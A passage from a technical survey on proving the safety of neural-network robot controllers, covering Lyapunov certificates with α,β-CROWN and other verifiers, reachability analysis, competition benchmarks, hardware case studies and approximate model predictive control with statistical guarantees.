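Plain interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x^+$ between −1.5 and 1.5. According to this bound, the state could move away from the target. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that $u$ is negative whenever $x$ is positive.

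Linear bounds keep that connection. When the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from $\ell < 0$ to $r > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{r\,(z-\ell)}{r-\ell}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Inserting these bounds in the formula for $x^+$ gives

$$x^+ \leq (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,x + 0.25.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound on $x^+$ is 1 and, by symmetry, the lower bound is −1. These bounds are tighter than before but still don't show that the state gets closer to the target.

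The tool then splits the box at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals $x$ and the second equals 0, so the tool finds exactly $x^+ = 0.5x$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 to 0, so together they give the true range. Splitting would not be enough without the linear expressions, since interval arithmetic on the right half still gives −0.5 to 1.

A better slope would also have worked here, without a split. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is $0.25x + 0.25$, which never exceeds 0.5. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

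The stability proof now needs only a Lyapunov function. We can use $V(x) = |x|$, which is itself a small network, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x \geq 0$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the computation reduces to $0.9x - 0.5x = 0.4x$, which is positive everywhere except at the target. The case $x \leq 0$ is symmetric.

For a deep network, the tool works backward from the output, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds until the bounds depend only on the state. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool usually splits a box along the variable with the largest product of bound slope and box width, because that variable contributes most to the uncertainty. If time runs out before every box is settled, the result is inconclusive.

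Products of two uncertain quantities are particularly hard to bound with linear functions, and conditions in continuous time contain many of them because they multiply the slope of $V$ by the speed of the robot. If both quantities range from −1 to 1, their product is zero at the centre of the box, but every linear lower bound is −1 or less there. Halving both ranges reduces this error to a quarter, but halving a box along every axis produces four boxes if there are two state variables, 64 if there are six and 4,096 if there are twelve.

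### Exact solvers and the worst case

Earlier proofs relied on general-purpose solvers. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical reasoning with arithmetic to search for a state that violates the condition or show that none exists. For Lyapunov functions, researchers most often use dReal, which handles sines and other nonlinear functions up to a small numerical tolerance. According to Yang and colleagues, SMT solvers have worked only for simple controllers, because the formula combining the controller, the model and the certificate is too complicated.

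Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU an on/off variable, which leaves a linear problem for each combination of values. A network with 100 ReLUs has about $10^{30}$ combinations, though a good solver rules out most of them in groups. The method scales better than SMT, but the rest of the problem has to be linear too. A pendulum's gravity term is a sine, so engineers must approximate it with straight-line segments, and the proof then applies to that approximation.

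Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks from an earlier study that had used mixed-integer programming. On a pendulum with two state variables, mixed-integer programming took 7.8 s and α,β-CROWN took 11.3 s, most of it startup time. α,β-CROWN was faster on the two larger systems. It took 129 s against 448 s on a cart that balances a pole (four state variables), and 217 s against 1,935 s on a model of a vertical take-off aircraft (six).

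In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a certificate made of ReLUs is valid. One state where the condition fails is enough to show that a certificate is invalid, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for showing that one is valid. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, any algorithm will take impractically long on some certificates. The result mirrors the one for Reluplex. Checking that $V$ falls is already this hard when the equations of motion are quadratic, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a complicated controller.

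The theorem covers the worst case, and Yarbrough and colleagues' own tool, Hyperlyve, shows that typical cases can be manageable. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each of them. Hyperlyve lists all the regions. To check that $V$ is positive in a region, it evaluates $V$ at the corners, because a linear function takes its lowest value at a corner. To check that $V$ falls, it only has to bound the equations of motion, because the slope of $V$ is constant within the region. The difficulty that the theorem predicts lies in the number of regions. One certificate with three state variables had 10,868 regions, and the tool took 43 s.

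### Training against counterexamples

A network trained only to perform well will rarely come with a certificate that passes. Researchers therefore usually train the certificate for the purpose, and often the controller with it, in a loop:

1. Train on a set of sampled states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. Search the whole region for counterexamples.
3. Add them to the training set and train again.
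4. When the search finds no more, run the verifier.

The search for counterexamples can use the verifier itself, which is thorough but slow, or the faster downhill search from the second step of α,β-CROWN. The faster search can miss counterexamples, but this doesn't affect the validity of the final proof. Yang and colleagues found that it guided training well enough that they had to run the slow verification only once, at the end. Hyperlyve instead uses its verifier in every round, since the verifier returns counterexamples from many regions at a time. In one round for a pendulum with a neural controller, it found 15.

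The loop has trouble when it starts from a poor controller, because new counterexamples then appear faster than training removes them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, add a preliminary stage that first finds out roughly where the controller works. They train $V$ to approximate

$$W(x) = \tanh\left(a \int_0^\infty \lVert \phi(t,x) \rVert^p \, dt\right),$$

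where $\phi(t,x)$ is the robot's state at time $t$ after starting from $x$, measured relative to the target, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the robot is from the target over its whole path. It is finite if the robot settles there quickly enough and infinite if the robot never does. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so $W$ is below 1 inside the region of attraction and equals 1 outside.

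This guides where the training procedure samples. The procedure takes some states from inside the current estimate of the region and some from outside, and enlarges the training box whenever successful paths leave it. Random sampling would be impractical for larger systems. For the cart and pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so nearly all random states would have fallen outside the region.

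Li and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, on the cart and pole and on a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. With random sampling, or without the preliminary stage, no run succeeded. With the preliminary stage alone, all the sampled paths converged in every run, yet the search for counterexamples still found states where $V$ did not decrease. Those controllers may well have been fine, but their certificates were invalid, which simulation alone would not have revealed.

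### How large the regions and systems are

Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The highest figure is for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, so a region about seven times as long in every direction has 150,000 times the volume. More importantly, they did not prove that this region is a region of attraction. They searched it for counterexamples and found none. Among the regions they did prove, the largest gain was a factor of about 330, for the cart and pole.

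They also report that their extension of α,β-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, although the run times they list imply a minimum speedup of about 30 times. For one oscillator, dReal took almost eleven hours and α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. All these comparisons involve systems with two state variables. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

The next table lists some of the larger proofs. Every system in it is a mathematical model, and none of the experiments used a physical robot.

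| System | State variables | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | Region of attraction, in discrete time | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar (Yang and colleagues) | 8 | Region of attraction, in discrete time | 8.9 hours |
| Cart and pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Region of attraction, in continuous time | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues) | 6 | The robot never leaves one level set | 58 hours |
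| Two-joint arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | $V$ falls throughout a box | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic model without a controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | $V$ falls throughout a box | 77 seconds |

The lidar example comes closest to a robot that has to sense its surroundings. The simulated drone measures distances along six rays, and a second network estimates its state from them. The eight variables include the errors of that estimate, so the proof covers both networks. The proof assumes the lidar readings are exact, and Yang and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

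For the two-joint arm, the controller was a network with four layers of 64 units, and the box covered joint angles up to 22.5° from the target. Three competing tools timed out or failed on this arm. The epidemic model has more state variables than any robot in the table, but its equations are simple and it has no controller, so results on it are weak evidence about robots.

Controllers for systems larger than this are tested rather than proved safe. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor flying in three dimensions, with 12 state variables. More than a million simulated flights from its supposed region of attraction all reached the target. If these flights were independent random samples, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. But the search for counterexamples kept finding states where $V$ did not decrease, so the Lyapunov condition did not hold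 throughout the region and could not be proved.

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers offers a more independent comparison, because its organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. One benchmark consists of 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a planar quadrotor, each restricted to a randomly chosen band of values of $V$. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved the condition in 68 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12. No other tool proved the condition in any case, although two found some of the counterexamples.

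α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed this benchmark, so Vibecheck's result is the more surprising one. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", which means that AI wrote the code at their direction. The benchmark is also easier than it sounds, because a small ReLU network stands in for the quadrotor's equations. The proofs apply to that network, and someone would still have to bound how far it deviates from the equations, and how far those deviate from a drone.

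Another benchmark tests whether learned safety certificates keep systems with two to six state variables within their limits. Three tools solved all 12 cases, but half of those certificates turned out to be faulty. Like the Lyapunov benchmark, this one involved no physical robot.

The competition also suggests that network size is not the main obstacle. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far more than any controller in the table is likely to have. Those questions concern small changes to a given image, whereas a Lyapunov proof has to cover every state from which the robot might start. Questions about a fixed network have also become much easier to answer. Three tools solved all 186 cases based on the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, within a limit of about two minutes per case. Some of these cases originally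 took days.

### Disturbances and faulty proofs

All these conditions assume that the model predicts the next state exactly. The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a version that tolerates disturbances. If a disturbance can raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ per step, the condition becomes

$$V(x^+) \leq (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \nu.$$

This is the recursion for the width of a tube in another form, and $V$ settles at or below $\nu/\kappa$. The robot stays in the level set as long as $\nu/\kappa \leq \rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a disturbance can add at most a tenth of $\rho$ to $V$ at each step. The verifier has to treat each disturbance as an additional input, which enlarges the box and slows the proof. As with a tube, engineers also need a bound on the disturbance that holds on the real robot.

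A software error can also invalidate a finished proof. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind the earlier mixed-integer study had skipped parts of the box for the take-off aircraft, and the corrected version no longer produced a proof. Li and colleagues found a different mistake in two other studies, whose controllers did not output the command that holds the system at its target. The target was therefore not a resting point, and the system could not converge to it as claimed.

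In the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. In the long term, they aim to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers who rely on such a result would benefit from running a second verifier, though only one other could handle the Lyapunov benchmark.

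## Computing every state a neural controller can reach

Finding a certificate is often the hardest part of a Lyapunov or barrier proof. Reachability analysis does without one. It follows a whole set of states forward in time:

1. Choose the states in which the robot might start.
2. Compute limits on the commands that the network can output anywhere in this set.
3. Compute an enclosure of the next states, meaning a region that is sure to contain all of them.
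4. Repeat from that enclosure until the chosen horizon ends or the enclosure touches a forbidden region.

The enclosures are usually larger than the exact sets, which Li and colleagues note are intractable to compute for nonlinear robots with neural controllers. Each enclosure still contains every state the robot can reach at that step. The first set contains every starting state, and if one enclosure contains every state the robot can be in, the next contains every state that can follow. If no enclosure touches the forbidden region, the robot can't enter it within the horizon.

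If an enclosure touches the forbidden region, the system could be either safe or unsafe. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, stress that the answer "unknown" occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures. Most tools therefore also run simulations, since one simulated path into the region shows that the controller is unsafe.

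A successful proof covers only the chosen starting set and horizon. It extends to all time if a later enclosure fits inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies again from that point.

### How over-estimates compound

The network from the Lyapunov example computes $u = -x$, and the next state is $x + 0.5u$, so the state halves at every step. Suppose $x$ must never exceed 2. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, no real path goes above 1.

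Interval arithmetic, which treats the state and command as independent, again bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The second step starts from this wider range and gives a bound of 2.25, which is past the limit, so the proof fails.

Splitting the starting set into 20 equal pieces and following each one separately helps for a while:

| Step | True range | Enclosure, one piece | Enclosure, 20 pieces |
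|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.55 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.35 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 | ±0.41 |
| 9 | ±0.002 | ±38 | ±1.92 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 | ±2.88 |

The pieces move towards zero as they should, but each still gets 50% wider at every step, and the widening eventually outweighs the movement. With 200 pieces the proof holds until step 14, so ten times the work adds five steps. Splitting again at every step would stop the growth in this example, but with six state variables, 20 pieces along each axis make 64 million pieces in total.

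The linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses keep the link between state and command, but relations between state variables can still be lost from one step to the next. Suppose a system has two state variables and its state turns by 45° around the origin at each step. An upright square of starting states never changes size, but after one step it stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool continues from such a box at every step, then after a full turn the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the real square, which is back where it started.

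### Better shapes and longer computations

A zonotope, a shape built by adding up line segments, can be rotated without growing. Polynomial zonotopes can also have curved sides. To pass such a shape through a nonlinear function, a tool replaces the function with a polynomial and adds a bound on the error. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near one point. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their accuracy over the whole set. For the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials produced proofs in some cases where the answer had been "unknown", but it makes no difference for robots whose equations are already polynomials.

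Some shapes can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses one, but its complexity grows with the total number of ReLUs, across all time steps, that could be either on or off. The method therefore has to over-estimate somewhat to keep the computation manageable.

Another remedy is to treat several steps as one long computation, so the tool never has to store an intermediate box. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) do this for the whole horizon and split wherever the bounds are too loose. They still call scalability the central obstacle, because existing tools can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real applications.

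### Working backwards from the forbidden region

A tool can also compute which states could lead into the forbidden region. In the one-variable example, suppose the system operates between −10 and 10, and we want to know which states could step past 2. The previous state is the next state minus $0.5u$. If $u$ could be anything up to 10, the previous state could be as low as −3, which is a loose bound. But for states above −3, the network's command is at most 3, so the previous state must be at least 0.5. Repeating the argument raises the bound to 2.25, then 3.13, and it approaches the true value, 4.

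Three passes are enough to make the failed proof succeed. After one step, the forward enclosure had an upper bound of 1.5. Only states above 2.25 can exceed the limit in one step, so the second step is safe too.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of refinement to robots with nonlinear dynamics. Working backward from a forbidden region, the method encloses every state that could enter the region under some disturbance. For a goal region, it computes a set of states that are certain to reach the goal under every disturbance, so the set may omit some states that qualify but never includes one that doesn't. On a rotating body with six state variables, refinement reduced the volume of the backward enclosure by a factor of about 200, equivalent to making it about 2.4 times narrower in each dimension.

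FABRIC computes most of the horizon forwards and the last few steps backwards, then checks whether the two results are compatible. Its authors report speedups of up to seven times on a simple car model. That figure compares each FABRIC proof with a full forward run, but a single forward run covers both the goal and the forbidden region, while FABRIC needs a separate proof for each. Adding the two gives a fairer comparison, shown here for the largest controllers:

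| Simulated system | State variables | Forward only | FABRIC, both proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 s | 26 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 49 min | 13 min |
| Rotating body | 6 | 2.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

So the method pays off on one system out of three. On the car, only three of the 50 steps ran backwards.

### Enclosures on a graphics card

A robot that plans as it moves can't use computations that take minutes or hours. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, limit their enclosures to a fixed, mostly linear form that a graphics card can process in large batches. For a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, their tool enclosed 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 s. The enclosure's position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled paths.

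Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a single quadrotor with a neural controller to up to five times its usual length, 42% of the enclosures grew without limit. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

They also built the tool into a planner and ran it about ten times a second on a Kuka robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block. They describe this hardware test as qualitative. The planner penalizes plans whose enclosures touch a forbidden region but does not rule them out, so it can still choose one if the alternatives score worse. The enclosures are also computed for a learned model of the block, and a real block may move differently.

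### The yearly competition

The ARCH-COMP competition compares reachability tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 neural control problems, each a mathematical model.

The largest problems have 12 state variables. In one, a quadrotor must climb to a given height and stay there, within a five-second horizon. The tool CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach found a proof only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

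The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, though. A spacecraft docking problem has four variables and linear equations of motion, yet nobody has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance. A cart that balances a pole also has four variables. Its controller acts every 20 ms, so ten seconds takes 500 steps, and over-estimates can compound at each one. The only proof for the cart came from CORA, and it covered starting ranges 40% as wide as the problem specified.

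How engineers train the network can matter more than which verification tool they use. For a small robot that steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 s to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 s to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The proof also depends on how often the controller updates its command. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous updates, under which the same controller fails.

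None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. The list of solved and unsolved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some of them.

### A gliding drone modelled on a seed

The competition problems are tidier than many real ones. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried the tools on a centimetre-scale drone that glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. The simulated drone has six state variables, and its network has only 11 neurons between input and output. The drone was supposed to follow a straight line downwards.

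CORA couldn't process the full aerodynamic equations, and even with simplified ones the enclosures tended to grow uncontrollably. To get results, Kessler and colleagues had to split the starting set, use time steps of 0.01 s, and vary only the starting height, with fixed starting values for the other five variables. Some computations took more than eight hours.

Kessler and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which looks for the small input changes that disturb the network's output most and trains the network to withstand them. CORA proved that the drone would be close enough to the line after 20 s with the adversarially trained network, but could not prove this with the ordinary one. They caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have learned the task better.

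A separate check of the network alone determined how far above the line the drone had to be before the network was certain to pitch it down. Adversarial training reduced this distance from 46 to 30 units, and another training method reduced it to 27. But the training flights covered only about 41 units horizontally, so even the best of these guarantees has no practical value. The study concludes that the training methods help but are "limited in scope and usefulness", mainly because of the tools and the complexity of the drone's motion.

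### A verified racing car on a real track

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, moved verified controllers from simulation to a small racing car. A neural network steered the car through a hallway with a right-angled corner at up to about 2.4 m/s, using lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The proof had to show that the car never came within 0.3 m of a wall for seven seconds, long enough to take the corner.

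The starting positions covered a range of only 20 cm, but the tool, Verisig, had to divide it into pieces of 0.5 cm or even 0.2 cm. For one controller, each of the 100 pieces took 69 minutes on average, or about 115 hours of computing in total. The network accounted for about a tenth of that time. Most of the time went into modeling the car and the lidar, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates two cases to follow. The real lidar has 1,081 rays, while Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 rays and nearly finished verifying one that used 41.

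Ivanov and colleagues then ran all 12 of the 21-ray controllers, ten times each in two versions of the hallway. In the first version, they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, because a reflected ray makes a wall look like open space, which the proof assumed never happens.

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
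| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the covered hallway, the unverified controllers did about as well as the verified ones (90% against 91%), so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. An unverified controller isn't necessarily unsafe, and the remaining crashes came from lidar faults that the proof didn't account for.

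In the unchanged hallway, five of the seven verified controllers had 9 safe runs out of ten, and the other two had 0 and 2. Those two were also the ones that Verisig could verify only in 0.2 cm pieces, which Ivanov and colleagues read as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes. The effort needed to verify a controller may therefore be a useful warning, but these two were also trained with a different algorithm from the other five, which could equally explain the crashes.

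Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect of the reflections in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, which left one of the verified controllers safe in only 24% of runs. They tried to train a network that could handle such faults but failed. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated the reflections as adversarial noise.

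## Neural networks trained to copy a model predictive controller

The verified controllers described so far were networks that first learned to control a robot and then needed a safety proof. Approximate MPC instead trains a network to copy a model predictive controller that already has a proof. The network runs much faster than the solver, which helps when a robot needs commands sooner than an optimiser can compute them. But the copy is never exact, so the original proof doesn't automatically cover it.

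Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, classify such methods by whether they keep the original controller's guarantees strictly, with some probability or not at all. Plain copying keeps none of them. They note that most of the methods have so far worked only in simulation.

### Moving the optimisation offline

The command that MPC chooses depends only on the current state and the target. The controller is therefore a function, $\pi_{\text{MPC}}(x)$, even if nobody can write down a formula for it. Engineers can copy it in four steps:

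1. Pick a large number of states from which the optimisation problem has a solution.
2. Solve the problem for each state and store the first command.
3. Train a network $\pi_{\text{net}}$ to output the stored command for each state.
4. Run only the network on the robot.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They solved 1.6 million problems to train a network with about 100 hidden units. The solver took 0.71 s per command on average, and the network took 3 ms. The whole procedure, including the tests described below, took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

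Small errors matter because MPC often drives a system up to its limits, where there is no braking force to spare. Errors also build up, because a slightly wrong command takes the robot to a state the MPC would have avoided, where the network may have few training examples and make a larger mistake.

A training method called DAgger reduces this problem. It runs the robot with the partly trained network, computes the MPC's actions for the states the network reached, and adds those states and actions to the training data. In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues compared DAgger with plain copying and several other learning methods on a simulated arm with flexible links. DAgger was by far the best at reaching the target.

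### Leaving room for the network's error

Hertneck and colleagues treat the network's error as a disturbance. If the network's command never differs from the MPC's by more than $\eta$, the robot moves as it would under the MPC with a disturbance of up to $\eta$ added to each command. For the cart, a command error of 0.2 m/s² over one step changes the position by 1 mm and the speed by 0.02 m/s. If the MPC's tube allows for such errors, its guarantee still holds when the network replaces it.

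The tube must allow an error that a network can achieve. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier design, which bounded the growth of errors much more crudely, would tolerate an error of at most $10^{-41}$ in the reactor. Their design tolerates an error of 0.0051 in a command that ranges from 0 to 2.

A physical robot also deviates from its model. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, therefore divide the disturbance $w$ that the MPC tolerates per step into two parts:

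$$w = w_{\text{model}} + w_{\text{net}}.$$

To see why this works, let $x_{\text{real}}$ be the state the robot reaches under the network's command, $\hat{x}_{\text{net}}$ the state the model predicts for that command, and $\hat{x}_{\text{MPC}}$ the state it predicts for the MPC's command. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert x_{\text{real}} - \hat{x}_{\text{MPC}} \rVert \;\leq\; \underbrace{\lVert x_{\text{real}} - \hat{x}_{\text{net}} \rVert}_{\leq\, w_{\text{model}}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat{x}_{\text{net}} - \hat{x}_{\text{MPC}} \rVert}_{\leq\, w_{\text{net}}} \;\leq\; w.$$

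If the tube allows 1 cm of deviation per step and the model can be off by 0.6 cm, the network's error must not shift the robot by more than 0.4 cm. Engineers can check the network's error entirely in simulation, but they have to measure the model's error on the robot.

### Testing the copy with Hoeffding's inequality

Hertneck and colleagues compare the network with the MPC along randomly chosen simulated runs, because checking every state is impossible. A run passes if the network's error stays within the limit at every step. The starting states are drawn independently, so the runs are independent of one another. They count whole runs rather than individual states because successive states within a run are closely related.

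Suppose a fraction $\tilde{\mu}$ of $p$ runs pass, and let $\mu$ be the true probability that a new run passes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample is misleading:

$$P\bigl(|\tilde{\mu} - \mu| \geq \varepsilon\bigr) \leq 2e^{-2p\varepsilon^2}.$$

If engineers accept a chance $\delta$ of being misled, they set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}.$$

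With confidence $1-\delta$, the true probability is then at least $\tilde{\mu} - \varepsilon$. At 99% confidence, a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes about 26,500 runs and a margin of 0.001 takes 2.65 million. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, which is a big advantage over the verification tools. But every step of every run requires solving the MPC problem for comparison, and the result applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution.

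For the reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. With a margin of 0.0087, at least 99% of new runs should pass, as required. The stated 99% confidence level is slightly too high, because the procedure adds runs and repeats the test until the network passes or the number of runs reaches a limit, and each repetition gives an inadequate network another chance to pass by luck. This hardly matters here because Hoeffding's inequality gives a much wider margin than necessary when nearly all runs pass. An exact calculation from the roughly 45 failures puts the failure rate below 0.2%.

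### An impact wrench with a one-millisecond deadline

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a battery-powered wrench. Up to 40 times a second, its motor winds up a spring that throws a rotating hammer against the part that turns the bolt. If the hammer rebounds too far, it reaches the end of its groove, and the resulting vibrations can harm the user and wear out the tool. The controller has to set the motor's torque every millisecond.

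Benazet and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 50 units on 1.5 million solutions from an MPC that used a physical model with a Gaussian process correction. They then simulated 35,000 runs. A run passed if the difference between the network's outputs and the MPC's never exceeded 2% of the outputs' full range.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 97.99% |
| Margin at 99% confidence | 0.0087 |
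| Lower bound on the pass probability | 0.971 |
| Required pass probability | 0.970 |

The network passed by a thousandth. An exact calculation would give a higher lower bound, about 0.978, so the narrow result is no reason for concern. A bigger problem is that passing doesn't guarantee the hammer will stay within its rebound limit. The MPC treats that limit as soft, using slack variables that let the solver exceed it with a penalty, so even a perfect copy could drive the hammer to the end of its groove.

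The 2% limit also has no connection to safety. In Hertneck and colleagues' method, the error limit is the disturbance that the MPC provably tolerates, but the wrench's MPC has no tube and therefore no proven tolerance. The result shows that the network closely imitates a controller that performed well in simulation. It doesn't bound the rate of harmful rebounds, and some of the failed runs may have been harmless.

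The failure rate is also easy to underestimate. The model leaves out the impacts, so each run presumably covers the time between two of them. If the wrench's real states resemble the sampled ones, a 2% failure rate at 40 impacts a second would mean that the network exceeds its error limit almost once a second.

On a desktop processor, the solver took 115.9 ms on average and the network 0.24 ms, but the network's slowest evaluation took 1.64 ms, longer than the deadline. On the test bench, a microcontroller ran the network a thousand times a second, alongside the software that estimates the wrench's state.

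In a simulation of 40 consecutive impacts, the network and the MPC both kept the hammer within its limit, while a conventional speed controller repeatedly exceeded it. The hardware test, in which Benazet and colleagues switched from the speed controller to the network during operation, provides less evidence about safety. They show about one second of data from the network, and the bolt offered only moderate resistance, so neither controller reached the safety limit. The network controlled the spring's angle at impact more consistently than the speed controller, but it settled at 0.16 rad instead of the intended 0.2 rad, probably because of model mismatch.

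### The first test on a robot arm

In 2020, Nubert and colleagues controlled a physical KUKA LBR4+ robot arm with a neural network trained to copy an MPC. They describe their experiments as the first to show that this kind of control works on real robots.

They first ran the robust MPC itself, which moved the arm's hand to a target while avoiding obstacles. The largest model mismatch they measured was 0.06, and they designed the MPC for 0.1. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. But the solver was so slow that the MPC could plan only every 400 ms, and the arm took 400 to 800 ms to respond to a new target.

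The network took 1 ms, about 200 times faster, and cut the response time to between 1 and 40 ms. It had 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters, and learned from about 50 million solved examples. To make learning easier, Nubert and colleagues left out the obstacles and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself. The study's obstacle avoidance results therefore apply only to the MPC.

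The network also failed the statistical test. Only about 90% of the sampled states met the error limit, and a run passes only if all of its states do. If errors were independent, just 7% of one-second runs, with 25 decisions each, would pass. Real errors cluster, so the true pass rate is probably higher, but Nubert and colleagues say it was too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. They saw no failures in the experiments they report. The network sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, which they attribute mainly to measurement noise and strong corrections.

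### A bound that needs no random tests

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the random tests with a calculation. Suppose that the network's error is at most $e_D$ on its training data, and that the nearest training state is a distance $r$ away. If the MPC's command changes by at most $L_{\text{MPC}}$ per unit of distance, and the network's by at most $L_{\text{net}}$, then

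$$\lVert \pi_{\text{MPC}}(x) - \pi_{\text{net}}(x) \rVert \leq (L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{net}})\, r + e_D.$$

If the training states lie close enough together, this bound is below $\eta$ everywhere and the network inherits the guarantee of the robust MPC.

The main difficulty is the number of training states required. Suppose the cart's MPC tolerates an error of 0.2 m/s², $e_D$ is 0.05 and both rates of change are 5. Every state must then lie within 0.015 of a training state. A grid covering distances up to 3 m and speeds up to 3 m/s needs 100 values per variable, which makes 10,000 states for the cart's two variables and would make a trillion for six.

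MPC commands can also jump. If a box blocks the robot's path, the MPC may steer left from one state and right from another a millimetre away. A network's output changes continuously, so close to the dividing line it has to be wrong on at least one side, and it may steer straight at the box. Alsmeier and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such cases, because it requires a training state that is close enough and in the same region of smooth behaviour. They acknowledge that a dense grid alone doesn't ensure this. They demonstrated the method on a simulated reactor with four state variables.

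### Checking the network's plan before using it

All these methods put the network inside the proof. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, found a way to take it out again without bringing back the solver. Their network outputs a complete plan, with a command for every step of the horizon, and the robot checks the plan before using it:

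1. The network proposes a plan for the current state.
2. The robot simulates the plan once with its model. The plan is safe if it meets every constraint and ends in the terminal set.
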